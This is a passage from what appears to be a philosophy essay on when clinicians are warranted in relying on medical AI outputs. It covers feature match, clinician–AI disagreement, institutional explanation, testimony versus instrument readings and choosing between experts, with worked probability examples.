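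The remaining difference Hanhart and Zohar point to is that a model is validated across a population, while a doctor has to decide about one patient. They say that before AI, grading standards connected the two by using clinical concepts that a doctor could apply to a single patient. This is the closest they come to defending feature match. But a grade is informative about a patient only because earlier patients with that grade tended to fare in a certain way, so grading standards depend on populations too. Their advantage is that a doctor can see whether the patient meets them.

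As a remedy, Hanhart and Zohar propose that clinicians know which population a system was validated on, which imaging conditions make it perform poorly and how it has failed before. This does not require access to the model's features. They compare this knowledge to what a doctor needs when prescribing a drug, which includes its uses, contraindications and harms but not how it is synthesised.

Ibrahim and Hudson answer the objection differently. A doctor who doesn't fully understand why a patient deteriorated can at least reconsider the decisions that led there, and colleagues can examine the doctor's testimony about them. Some AI systems rule this out by design. The distinction matters for learning from mistakes and for being honest with patients, but it is weaker as a point about warrant, because a doctor's later account of a snap judgment may itself be a guess.

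### Noticing that an output is wrong

A better argument for requiring understanding is that some defeaters, or reasons to doubt an output, lie in the features the system responded to. Users who cannot recognise those features will miss these defeaters and keep believing outputs they should doubt.

For example, a dermatologist who learned that a high melanoma score came mainly from surgical ink on the skin would discount it. Detecting this fault takes only feature match, since the dermatologist only needs to know that the ink counted. In other faults, the system uses sensible features but connects them to its verdict in a strange way. To detect those, a user would need to compare the system's reasoning with a competent human's. The argument doesn't require the two to match, because a mismatch that the user can see alerts them to a possible fault.

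A well-known pneumonia model had a fault of this second sort. Theunissen and Browning recount how Caruana and colleagues described a model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of dying from pneumonia than other patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they ignored the model. London pointed out that the prediction was accurate for the patients in the data, because hospitals had treated those with asthma more aggressively. Doctors could see that something was odd because they shared the concept of asthma. But Theunissen and Browning argue that a standard explanation would have listed asthma as the most predictive factor and left the doctors still puzzled. To resolve the puzzle, they needed to know how hospitals had treated the patients in the data, and that the model's "risk" meant risk under the usual care.

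The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposes to prevent hidden faults by building models that people can interpret from the start. The usual alternative is post hoc explanation, in which a second program gives an account of what the opaque system did. Theunissen and Browning note that a doctor then depends on two systems, either of which may be unreliable. An interpretable model might add two points for an irregular border and one for uneven pigment, and the doctor can read that computation directly. According to Theunissen and Browning, Rudin argues that an interpretable model could in principle replace any inexplicable one.

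She argues for interpretability, which does not guarantee feature match. A dermatologist could follow a short formula over nameless pixel measurements without knowing whether it was responding to ink in the image. Interpretable models help people detect errors when the inputs are things like borders, pigment or blood pressure.

Blackman and Veerapen object that requiring interpretability can only reduce accuracy or leave it unchanged. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. This is true, but developers can't identify the best model with certainty. They choose one that does well on a limited set of data, and the more models they can choose from, the more likely it is that the chosen model's score reflects quirks of that data. A commentator whom Blackman and Veerapen quote makes this point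 in support of Rudin, suggesting that constraints on a model can make its performance more stable across settings. Blackman and Veerapen reply that this concerns particular models and not the whole class, and that developers can also guard against the problem by holding back data for testing. But hospitals buy particular models, so they should be compared on new patients. If Rudin is right that interpretable models can be just as accurate, hospitals have good reason to prefer them, but it wouldn't follow that a doctor is unwarranted in relying on an opaque model with an excellent record.

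The chief objection to the error-detection argument is that users who can see a system's features will also reject correct outputs. Suppose a system that chooses between two labels is right with probability *a*. A doctor studies its explanations and reverses a share *d* of its wrong labels and a share *f* of its right ones. The resulting accuracy is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*,

which is higher than *a* only if *d*/*f* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). For a system that is right 95 times in 100, the doctor must be more than 19 times as likely to reverse a wrong label as a right one. A doctor who reversed 80% of the wrong labels but also 10% of the right ones would reduce the accuracy from 95% to 89.5%. Whether clinicians can do better is an empirical matter, and Blackman and Veerapen cite a finding that they struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

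The calculation assumes that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad and that the doctor reverses every label that looks doubtful. A dermatologist can order a biopsy instead, which does little harm compared with a missed melanoma, so acting on doubts may be worthwhile even if many of the doubted labels are correct. Developers can also test for faults, as with marked and unmarked skin, but they will mostly find the ones they think of. Users with access to the features may notice a fault that nobody anticipated. Feature match is therefore a source of warrant in such cases, though not always a necessary one, since the dermatologist can also doubt a label because of the patient's history or the look of the mole.

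### When the doctor and the system disagree

Sometimes the only sign of an error is that the doctor disagrees with the AI system. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, argue that using algorithms in medical decisions involves epistemic and moral trade-offs rather than simply improving them. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, recount Grote and Berens's central case, in which a dermatologist and an AI system classify the same lesion differently, with similar confidence. Without knowing how the system reached its output, the dermatologist cannot easily tell how much weight to give it, or whether to reconsider the diagnosis.

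Two dermatologists in this position could discuss their judgments. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* describes how physicians who disagree explain their reasoning to each other and may discover each other's errors and blind spots, which they cannot do with an algorithm. That kind of exchange requires reasoning match, or at least enough feature match for the dermatologist to see what the system has detected.

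Grote and Berens do not conclude that the dermatologist should ignore the system. According to Pozzi and colleagues, they think deferring would seem reasonable, given that several experts' opinions have probably gone into training and validating it. Track records can support the same conclusion. If the system is right 95% of the time and the dermatologist 85%, and their mistakes are independent, then in cases where they disagree about whether a lesion is malignant the system is right with probability

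(0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.05) ≈ 0.77.

A hospital could avoid the assumption of independence by recording past disagreements and who turned out to be right.

Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm can outperform physicians only by sometimes contradicting them, and that physicians do not know how to use advice that conflicts with their own beliefs. If the dermatologist followed the system only when it seemed right, she would lose the benefit of its greater accuracy. Still, a figure like 77% is an average over many disagreements, and the dermatologist may know something about this patient that makes this disagreement unusual.

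### Combining an output with other facts

Pozzi and colleagues illustrate this possibility with their own example. A 75-year-old patient with a history of gastrointestinal bleeding has a small clot in the lung. A hypothetical system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, which prevent clots but increase the risk of bleeding. Dr Parker would rather monitor the patient, who is stable and worried about bleeding after earlier bad experiences. The system can compare the patient with many similar patients, while Parker can take account of what the patient says. Pozzi and colleagues think neither judgment should automatically prevail, and suggest that Parker might settle on a short course of treatment.

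Parker must decide how to combine the system's advice with the patient's history. The system is supposed to adjust its advice for bleeding risk. If it has already fully accounted for the history, Parker would be counting the same fact twice by treating the history as a further reason against the drug. If it has not, Parker would be wrong to leave the history out.

The general argument is that good clinical judgment combines a system's output with facts the system never received. To do this correctly, a clinician must know how far the output already reflects those facts, or facts correlated with them. That requires knowing which features the system used and roughly how much each counted. If this is right, feature match is necessary, though the system could still weigh the features in a way no human would.

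Suppose the lesion system gives a mole a 20% chance of being malignant, which is odds of 1 to 4. The patient then reports that the mole has doubled in size. If such growth is three times as common in malignant moles as in harmless ones, the odds rise to 3 to 4 and the probability to about 43%. But growing moles may have a distinctive look that the system has already detected. If growth is equally common among malignant and harmless moles with this score, the probability stays at 20%. The dermatologist can't tell from the score alone which figure is right.

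Funer's *The Deception of Certainty* (2022) gives a related reason for thinking that clinicians need more than an output. Medical statistics leave what Funer calls an epistemic gap between general findings and a particular patient, who may be an exception, and clinicians need a good deal of background knowledge to bridge it. Ibrahim and Hudson's main example, which is invented but modelled on known weaknesses of real sepsis systems, shows what can happen when doctors have only the output. A 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department feeling unwell and slightly confused. An AI system rates her risk from sepsis as low, so doctors see other patients first, and hours later she goes into septic shock. The system gave great weight to a fast pulse, but she was taking beta-blockers, which slow the heart. A doctor who knew how much the pulse counted might have seen that the rating was unreliable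 for her.

For this kind of reasoning, clinicians also need the model's output to mean what they take it to mean. Pierce and colleagues cite a review that found 44 definitions of acute kidney injury in models that predict it. Most of these definitions left out how much urine the patient was producing. A doctor who notices that a patient is passing little urine can't tell whether this is new evidence without knowing which definition the model uses.

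A reliabilist can object that statistics can combine the two judgments. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a method in which the clinician and the algorithm each assign probabilities to the possible diagnoses, and a formula adds and rescales them. With equal weights, this is an average. If a dermatologist and a system both put the probability of malignancy at 80%, the combined figure is also 80%. That is correct if they relied on the same evidence. But if the probability was 50% beforehand and each had independent evidence, the odds should be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. The right formula depends on how much their evidence overlaps, which the clinician didn't know to begin with.

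The reliabilist can go further and measure the overlap. A hospital with enough records could check how often moles with a score of 20% turned out to be malignant when the patient had reported growth, and it would need no theory of the system's features to do so. In the sepsis case, a warning that the system is unreliable for patients on beta-blockers would have been enough. Often it is also enough to know the system's input. If the input was only a photograph, the score does not take the family history into account.

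These methods work for common facts that someone thought to record. Patients also tell doctors things that no study has counted, and the doctor has to judge whether the system could have taken them into account. This is the strongest case for feature match. Even here, the doctor can still believe the original output without feature match, but is left unsure how far to revise it in light of new information.

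### Control without understanding

A community could be worse off for accepting many AI outputs, even if each one is well supported. Heidari and Mohseni make this kind of argument in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (October 2026). They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but gives no reasons. They say people should use its answers, but that in a world that relied on it, nobody could explain why a vaccine worked or continue the research if the oracle were withdrawn.

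They argue that one indispensable aim of science is lasting understanding, which members of a human community share and pass on. They divide this into the ability to explain claims, to challenge and if necessary reject them, and to carry on without depending on a particular AI system. A correct answer that nobody can explain adds to knowledge but not to understanding. If AI performs the whole cycle of research, including the checks that would expose its errors, a community can gradually lose all three abilities even as it accumulates correct results. Scientists should therefore delegate a task to AI only if they can still understand, defend and contest the results, and will keep the skills to do so.

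Heidari and Mohseni assume throughout that AI is more accurate than human researchers, so their argument doesn't depend on the flaws of current AI. As an example, they cite the large set of new mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, many with proofs that a computer can check in the language Lean. A checked proof is correct whether or not anyone understands it, and a mathematician can follow every line and still not see why the theorem holds.

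Ortmann points out that scientists already depend on one another. Heidari and Mohseni reply, much as Koskinen does, that with an opaque AI there may be nobody who understands the matter. They give the same reply to the objection that science is always losing skills, such as calculating by hand. When researchers gave up those tasks, other people, such as toolmakers and teachers, usually still understood them. Mathematicians came to accept the computer proof of the four-colour theorem partly because people had designed its strategy and understood the program that checked the cases.

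A more serious objection is that if AI could find a cure years sooner, insisting that people understand the research could lead to deaths. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use a treatment that has passed clinical trials before anyone can explain it. They would label the finding "verified" but not yet "understood", require later papers that depend on it to disclose this, and give priority to explaining the findings whose failure would do most harm. In exceptional emergencies, they would let a democratic process suspend the requirement for the research itself. They admit that their approach would still cause some delay, because explaining a result that already works takes time that could be spent finding another.

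The argument has limited force against reliabilism because Heidari and Mohseni grant that reliability may be enough for knowledge. They object to a pattern of reliance, and a dermatologist who believes one well-tested label does not threaten a community's understanding of skin cancer. Pierce and colleagues similarly hold that accuracy justifies treatment now as long as researchers keep looking for causes whose discovery would improve the care of future patients.

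Part of the argument does concern warrant. A system that has been accurate so far may not stay accurate in new areas, and people need some way to check it that does not depend entirely on AI. Pathologists currently provide that check for the lesion system. If another AI took over the pathology and other AIs checked its work, all the evidence that the systems were accurate might come from the systems themselves. People could get independent evidence by observing which patients fell ill, but they would need enough medical understanding to interpret what they saw.

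Even so, the argument would not show that people and the AI need any particular grade of match. It requires people to understand skin cancer, vaccines or the theorem, and they might do so without following the AI's reasoning. Mathematicians could, for example, find a different proof from the AI's. The community would need reasoning match only if there were no way to reach an explanation except through the AI's own reasoning.

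### Leaving the understanding to an institution

Few of these arguments require every user to understand the system. Patients do not understand it, and a busy doctor could hardly study every model in the hospital. A weaker view would therefore require understanding only within an institution, which individual users could rely on. Theunissen and Browning offer the most developed account of what the institution would have to provide.

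Theunissen and Browning start from Helen Nissenbaum's observation that a surgical consent form does not give patients enough information to justify letting someone operate on them. Patients accept the form because they already trust the institution of medicine, with its long training, certification and peer oversight. Theunissen and Browning think that accuracy scores and post hoc explanations likewise mean little to a doctor who has no reason to trust the people who produced them. They want institutions to give an "institutional explanation" of why a system will work in a particular clinic, including what its designers assumed, how clinicians took part in the design, and how the institution will detect failures.

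Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease shows why the setting matters. It was about 90% accurate on sharp, well-lit photographs, but many photographs taken in clinics were blurred or dark, and the system often could not read them. An explanation also has to be kept up to date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted Epic's system for predicting which patients would deteriorate, without independent tests. Theunissen and Browning think this was arguably no riskier than the alternatives when so little was known. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and medical knowledge had changed but the algorithm had not, so the original grounds for relying on it no longer held.

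Their example of the pulse oximeter is even more instructive, because it involves no opacity. The device shines light through a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through. Its developers had tested it mainly on white people, and a 2020 study found that it often overestimated oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. Anyone could follow how the device worked, but only a comparison with blood samples showed the extent of the error.

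Theunissen and Browning also describe a patient whose doctors pressed her to have another round of chemotherapy because an AI system predicted that the treatment would make her cancer less likely to return. The doctors could not tell her how developers had trained the system, which cancers it was most reliable for, which factors it had considered or when anyone had last evaluated it. Without knowing anything about the system's features, an institution could answer all of these questions except the one about factors.

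Some knowledge of features may still be necessary. Theunissen and Browning want engineers and doctors to work out together what kinds of pattern a system detects. A hospital could learn this way that the pneumonia model's predictions depended on patients receiving the usual care. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that more information may not resolve a disagreement between a doctor and a system, and that hospitals need a procedure set in advance, such as review by a second physician.

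None of this requires anyone to know why the system gave a particular output. A hospital could tell a dermatologist how developers built and tested the lesion system, where it fails and who audits it, even if nobody at the hospital or the company could say why it labelled a particular mole malignant. Theunissen and Browning accept that explaining a system in this way may be enough to justify using it. Their view is therefore closer to Schmidt and Blatt's proposal for certifiers than to the strong understanding-based view, which requires someone in the institution to be able to trace each label to reasons a dermatologist could recognise.

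## Whether AI output is testimony or an instrument reading

A patient who believes her mole is malignant because a pathologist told her so believes it on testimony. When she believes her thermometer, she relies on an instrument reading, since nobody has told her anything. The lesion system's label resembles testimony because it is an English word, and it resembles an instrument reading because nobody chose to say it about this mole. If the label is testimony, the conditions for believing other people apply to it, including the condition that the hearer understands what the speaker says. If it is an instrument reading, it may not matter whether the system and its user share any concepts.

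### What a hearer needs in order to believe a speaker

In *Testimony*, Gelfert (2018) cites David Hume's remark that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from what other people report. Philosophers agree that people learn this way but disagree about what entitles them to believe what they hear.

Reductionists, who follow Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* separates two versions. Global reductionists require reasons to think that people in general mostly tell the truth, but nobody has personally checked enough history, medicine and physics to have such reasons. Local reductionists, such as Elizabeth Fricker, require reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion.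 This requirement is easier to meet, but a visitor who asks a stranger for directions to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer while knowing almost nothing about the stranger. Three-year-olds also have little evidence of their parents' accuracy, and Fricker exempts them from the requirement.

A hospital that has compared the lesion system's labels with its own biopsies meets the local requirement better than the visitor does. A dermatologist who has only read about such a comparison may not meet the requirement, because her reasons come from the people who ran the comparison and she would need independent grounds for believing them.

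Non-reductionists hold that people may believe what they are told unless they have reason not to. Thomas Reid defended this view in the eighteenth century, and C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge have defended it more recently. Reid thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe one another, and to sense when a speaker can't be trusted. Critics reply that the view permits gullibility. In an example from Jennifer Lackey, someone sees aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, which seems to report that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against the report but would be foolish to believe it. Reid's grounds for trust are claims about people, so they don't extend to aliens or to a network that sorts photographs.

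The philosopher Adam Carter is more optimistic about chatbots, because users can filter what they read. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, works out what filtering could achieve. Suppose a share *a* of a chatbot's statements are true, and a user believes a true statement or ignores a false one with probability *b*. The probability that a statement the user believes is true is then

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

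With *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.9, this is about 0.93, so a careful user could get mostly true beliefs from a poor source. Iizuka admits that nobody knows whether people can filter AI statements this well. Filtering also leaves some cases undecided. If the lesion system is 95% accurate and the dermatologist 85%, as in the earlier example, and their errors are independent, about 99% of the labels she believed would be correct, but she would form no belief about the 18.5% of moles on which they disagreed.

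Lackey holds that hearers learn from a speaker's statements, so the statements have to be reliable, whatever the speaker believes. The hearer also needs some reason to accept them, though a weaker one than reductionists demand. In her best-known example, a creationist teacher teaches evolution accurately from the textbook without believing it. The pupils come to know that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*, although their teacher does not know it. By the same reasoning, the lesion system's lack of beliefs need not stop a dermatologist from learning from its labels.

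The example doesn't fully match the mole case, because the textbook's writers did know, whereas nobody knew anything about this mole before the system labelled it. In a closer case from Lackey, an eye doctor mistakenly tells a woman that her drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and tells a friend. She wasn't justified in believing her eyes, but they were working well, and Lackey argues that the friend, who never heard the warning, now knows about the badger. If Lackey is right, a hearer can gain warrant that nobody earlier in the chain had.

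On assurance views, which Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman defend, speakers who tell someone something invite the hearer to trust them and take responsibility for the truth of what they say. This assurance helps justify the hearer's belief, beyond any evidence the speakers' words provide. An assurance has to be given intentionally, unlike a fingerprint, which is evidence even if someone left it by accident. Because giving an assurance also requires taking responsibility, an AI system that cannot do so cannot give one on these views.

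Lackey objects with the case of an eavesdropper. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and a stranger with the same background information overhears. Only you received the assurance, but it is hard to see why your belief would be better justified than the stranger's. The dermatologist is in the stranger's position, since she has good evidence that the label is true but nobody has assured her of it. If the objection succeeds, her belief is no less justified for lacking that assurance.

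### Believing an instrument

Ernest Sosa's account of instruments requires that the instrument be reliable in the circumstances and that the user have a basis for assuming that it is. According to Iizuka, that basis can be the instrument's past success or what other people say about it. Sosa thinks we need no such basis for our eyes and ears, because evolution gave us senses we can trust by default.

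This is close to local reductionism, but it demands less of the dermatologist, who may have learned of the system's accuracy from a journal. So calling the system an instrument does not remove testimony from her reasons. She treats the label as a reading, but she also relies on the researchers' testimony about how accurate such readings are.

Sanford Goldberg distinguishes beliefs based on testimony from beliefs based on instruments by whether we can assess the source itself as rational and responsible. A human speaker can be irrational or irresponsible, but if a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used it, never the computer. The distinction explains why people resent a liar but not a broken clock. It doesn't show that beliefs based on instruments have less warrant. A good blood test, for example, can be better evidence than a patient's own account.

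### Freiman's third category and Iizuka's alternative

Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, thinks that beliefs acquired from chatbots are based on neither testimony nor instrument readings. Theories of instruments deal with needles, lights and numbers, while chatbots produce whole sentences. Theories of testimony deal with sentences but assume a human speaker with intentions, whom others can trust and hold responsible. Freiman therefore proposes a third category, technology-based belief, for beliefs acquired from natural-language content that has a non-human source. He rejects treating a chatbot's output as the collective testimony of the people who wrote its training text, because they never intended to say what it produces.

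Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, sets conditions for what he calls AI-testimony. The output must state a proposition or let the user infer one, an AI must generate it without direct human involvement, and receiving it must feel much like receiving testimony from a person. The last condition excludes most image classifiers. It also makes the category a poor guide to whether relying on the output is warranted. Suppose a developer connects the lesion system to a chatbot that turns "malignant" into "I'm sorry to say that this mole looks malignant." The output may now count as AI-testimony, but it comes from the same photograph and network, so the dermatologist has as much reason to believe it as before.

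Elizabeth Fricker's discussion of railway announcements supports this. She calls a recorded voice that reads out train times "fake testimony", but grants that a traveller who learns the voice is automatic keeps her grounds for believing it.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, criticises proposals like Freiman's for leaving the hard questions unanswered. Naming a category does not establish when to believe the things in it. Bell would treat an AI as if it were a human speaker when considering a particular question, then check whether any difference between them affects the answer. This is sensible so long as the check is thorough. For example, a confident diagnosis is usually evidence of some medical training when it comes from a person, but not when it comes from a chatbot.

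Iizuka would classify beliefs by how the recipient takes the output. Someone who reads "the sky is blue" and believes that the sky is blue takes the output at face value and treats its source as a speaker. Someone who works out a different belief from the same output treats the source as an instrument. For example, Iizuka keeps a clock ten minutes fast to avoid being late, and when it shows 1:55, he knows that it is 1:45. Because the clock is never right, he replaces Sosa's requirement that an instrument be reliable with a requirement that it be stable, meaning that its output varies with the facts in a constant way. The user must also know how the output varies with the facts.

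People can also treat speakers as instruments. Iizuka imagines a man who sees every colour reversed and says that a clear sky is yellow. A researcher who has studied him long enough can know from this that the sky is blue. Chatbots are well suited to this treatment because users can test them repeatedly and share what they find. When ChatGPT translated philosophy into Japanese, it often rendered "defeat", as in defeating a justification, with the word for losing a contest. Iizuka learned the pattern and corrected it.

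Under this classification, one dermatologist can accept the label "malignant" as true while another reads it as "about a 40% chance of melanoma in our clinic". Both can be warranted, but the first needs evidence that the label is usually true, and the second needs evidence of how often it is true in patients like hers. Since the recipient decides how to interpret the output, whether it is testimony matters less than what the recipient concludes from it and why.

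### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025) disagree in *The Testimony Gap*, arguing that an AI's inability to take responsibility affects how good a reason its output gives for believing something. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting a claim is an act that commits the speaker to defending it and accepting what follows from it. Others can hold the speaker to these commitments. Most philosophers agree that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for anything. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines cannot make assertions, and that their outputs, taken by themselves, give nobody a reason to believe anything.

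Brandom gives two examples of speakers who don't grasp what their words imply. A two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but does not grab a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what the sentence commits a speaker to, so others need not take the announcement seriously. A parrot reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things, but does not grasp that red things are coloured, or that they are not green. Brandom says the parrot works at most as a measuring instrument. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the parrot's squawks. They add that a chatbot can report that red things are coloured but cannot stop at a red light. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so Sparrow and Flenady's case now depends mostly on responsibility.

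This creates a difficulty called the testimony gap. Unless a person vouches for the system, its outputs are worthless as evidence. But that person may not be able to check the outputs, and cannot answer a challenge just by citing the machine's output. Sparrow and Flenady think this difficulty usually goes unnoticed because designers, manufacturers or regulators have already vouched for the machines people use.

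But the parrot counts against the claim that outputs are worthless unless someone vouches for them. Brandom accepts that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. A listener who has recorded how often the squawk was right has evidence, even if nobody else vouches for the bird. Sparrow and Flenady reply that the listener is then responsible for the inference. That is true, but so is someone who dates a tree by its rings, and the rings are still useful evidence.

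*El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa 2024) makes the related argument that people can believe one another partly because social norms punish liars with a loss of reputation, and that AI systems are not subject to these norms. The paper begins with a boy in chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors before his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT, which produced the correct diagnosis. A doctor's fear of disgrace is some evidence that the doctor's diagnosis is right. The mother had no such evidence for ChatGPT's diagnosis, but she could get other evidence by asking a doctor to test it.

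Sparrow and Flenady hold that AI outputs have no conceptual content, so on their view a system shares no concepts with its users. They still allow people to rely on it, and don't always require a complete explanation of how it works. It can be enough that someone with a record of sound judgment has observed it to be reliable over time. But they want the people affected to be able to assess what others infer from its outputs, such as whether a crime forecast justifies an arrest. That requires understanding how the system is used, which is possible without understanding its features.

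### What the hearer has to understand

Burge's principle gives hearers a right to accept only what is intelligible to them. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) helps to apply this principle by distinguishing statements that a layperson cannot understand because of their technical vocabulary from statements that a layperson understands but cannot tell are true. A patient usually understands "This mole is malignant" without being able to tell whether it is true. Not knowing how to check the diagnosis is no obstacle to believing it, since people consult experts about things they cannot check themselves.

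A patient who understands none of the pathologist's words can believe that whatever the pathologist said is true, and repeat it to a surgeon, but she has learned nothing about her mole. The same is true of a doctor who reads "class 4" without knowing that it means cancer.

Many people fall between these extremes. Burge described one in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). A patient has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it has affected his wrists and fingers. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he cannot have it in his thigh. The patient accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. Burge argued that the patient's earlier belief was about arthritis, and was false. If he had been using a private concept that covered thighs, he would have had no reason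 to accept the correction.

Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and history, in a community that uses "arthritis" for various complaints, including the one in his thigh. His belief would be true there, but it would not be about arthritis. So what people's words refer to depends partly on their community and the experts they defer to. Critics reply that the man's mistake shows he had a slightly different concept, or that he was wrong only about a word. But they have to explain how he and his doctor could disagree about the thigh.

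If Burge is right, people can believe what experts tell them while only half understanding it. Their partial understanding still limits what they can safely infer from it. Suppose a pathologist tells a patient that she has a "melanoma in situ", and she knows only that a melanoma is a dangerous skin cancer. She now has a warranted belief about her diagnosis and good reason to see a surgeon. If she concludes that she will probably die of it, she is mistaken, because "in situ" means that the cancer has not grown below the top layer of the skin, and surgery nearly always cures it. The pathologist's word gave her no warrant for that conclusion.

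All of this concerns what the words refer to, which is a matter of output match. Even output match is not always necessary, but the researcher could learn from the man who sees colours reversed only because she knew how his words differed from hers. Someone who takes an output at face value needs its words to apply to the same things as their own.

It is less clear whether the source must also mean the same by its words as its hearers do. In a case Iizuka adapted from the philosopher Peter Graham, an alien called Alan comes from a planet where the colour words are the reverse of ours, so "blue" means yellow. He also has lenses that, without his knowing, reverse the colours he sees. The sky looks yellow to him, so he calls it "blue". People who believe him seem to learn that the sky is blue, although he neither believes it nor means it. His colour words are accurate in our language because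 the two reversals cancel out. His hearers are lucky, however, because without the lenses he would call the sky "yellow".

Testimony does not seem to require feature match. A patient can believe a dermatologist who recognises a melanoma at a glance from a pattern that neither of them can describe. Testimony does not seem to require reasoning match either, since anyone can learn from a mathematician that a theorem is true without following the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two detectives who each report that exactly one person committed a theft. One has excellent evidence that it was Steph, and the other has excellent evidence that it was Seth, but neither mentions this. You are justified in believing that there was one thief, even though the detectives' reasons conflict.

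A defender of understanding-based views can object that these hearers already know that dermatologists and mathematicians have senses and minds much like their own, and had a similar upbringing. Perhaps people don't check for feature match in human speakers because they can safely assume it. Reid's defence of testimony rests on a shared human nature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* lists a related argument of Coady's, from the comprehensibility of testimony. If a community's reports hardly ever fitted the facts, outsiders could never work out what its words meant. Anyone who understands what people say therefore has some reason to think that much of it is true.

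That argument does not apply to the lesion system. Its developers attached the word "malignant" to one of its outputs, so a doctor would understand the label just as well if it were always wrong. A chatbot is a harder case, because it could hardly write pages of intelligible English without getting many ordinary facts right. But this is little evidence that it is accurate on a particular question. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, compares two sources of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead": a calibrated test with records that could expose a mistake, and a language model that produces the number because such numbers are common in that kind of text. The sentence means the same in both cases, but only the first source gives much reason to believe it.

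The objection shows that people have a default reason to believe one another which they lack for many AI systems, but it doesn't show that feature match is the only substitute. Goldman describes a driver resting with closed eyes who hears someone describe the passing cars. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it when he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. He needs to know whether the speaker can see the road, but he doesn't need a theory of the speaker's concepts. A track record can replace the default reason, and in the lesion case it can provide a stronger one.

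### Choosing between two experts

Goldman asked how a novice can justifiably choose between experts who disagree. The novice has no opinions on the subject worth relying on, and Goldman assumes she has no time to become an expert. Bell points out that people now face the same problem with AI systems, for instance when two skin apps give different answers about the same mole.

Whether the apps are experts is disputed. For Goldman, an expert has a large store of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to use them on new questions. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that even a very accurate AI system has genuine expertise. Majszak and Sartori respond to a similar denial in *AI, expertise, and the epistemic authority*. They say the comparison with experts was meant only to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority, and they add that something could be both a scientific instrument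 and an expert. The novice can leave this question open, since what she needs to know is which app is more likely to be right.

One of the five kinds of evidence Goldman says a novice might use is the arguments the experts give. A novice can seldom judge these directly, but may notice that one expert rebuts every point the other makes and is never rebutted in return. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, but warns that polish and quick replies are poor signs because debaters and witnesses can practise them. Classifiers that return only labels offer no arguments. Chatbots offer plenty, but they can write fluently on either side of a question, so their fluency is even weaker evidence of expertise than a human expert's.

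Agreement among other experts is more useful, provided that they don't copy one another. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so even a thousand of them add nothing to his credibility. AI systems trained on the same photographs may resemble these followers. Suppose two systems each tell malignant from benign correctly 90% of the time, and they agree. If their errors are independent, the shared label is right with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 99%. If each repeats half of the other's errors, this falls to 0.85/0.90, or about 94%, and if they make all the same errors, it is only 90%. A novice rarely knows how much the systems' errors overlap.

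The novice can also look for appraisals by people qualified to judge the experts, including degrees and licences. Goldman assumes that authorities qualify trainees who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the authorities consider fundamental. A medical degree is therefore partly evidence that a doctor reasons as the profession does. AI systems can have certificates too, but an opaque classifier's certificate cannot be evidence of this kind, because nobody can examine its reasoning as they can a trainee's.

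There is also evidence of interests and biases, though it is mostly about people. A company that sells skin treatments has an interest in the diagnosis, though its app may not, and the company chooses the training data and the threshold for a warning. Bell treats improper gaps in the training data as the counterpart of a human expert's bias. A novice could learn about such gaps if the company published a description of its data.

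The remaining source is the experts' track records, which Bell counts as the same kind of evidence for people and AI systems. This evidence is often better for AI, because researchers can run two apps on the same thousand moles and compare the labels with biopsies, and few doctors would agree to such a long test. The novice can use the result without understanding pathology, but she has to believe the researchers. If two teams report opposite results, she has to choose between experts again, this time between the human researchers.

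## Whether the output means what the user takes it to mean

A researcher who compares two skin apps' labels with biopsies assumes that "malignant" refers to malignancy in both apps. Reliabilists need this output match, in which an output means what the user takes it to mean. Defenders of understanding-based views need it too, because nobody can give reasons for an output without knowing what it means. Some philosophers of language doubt that output match is so easy to achieve, and one reply is that warranted reliance doesn't require it.

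### What makes an output mean something

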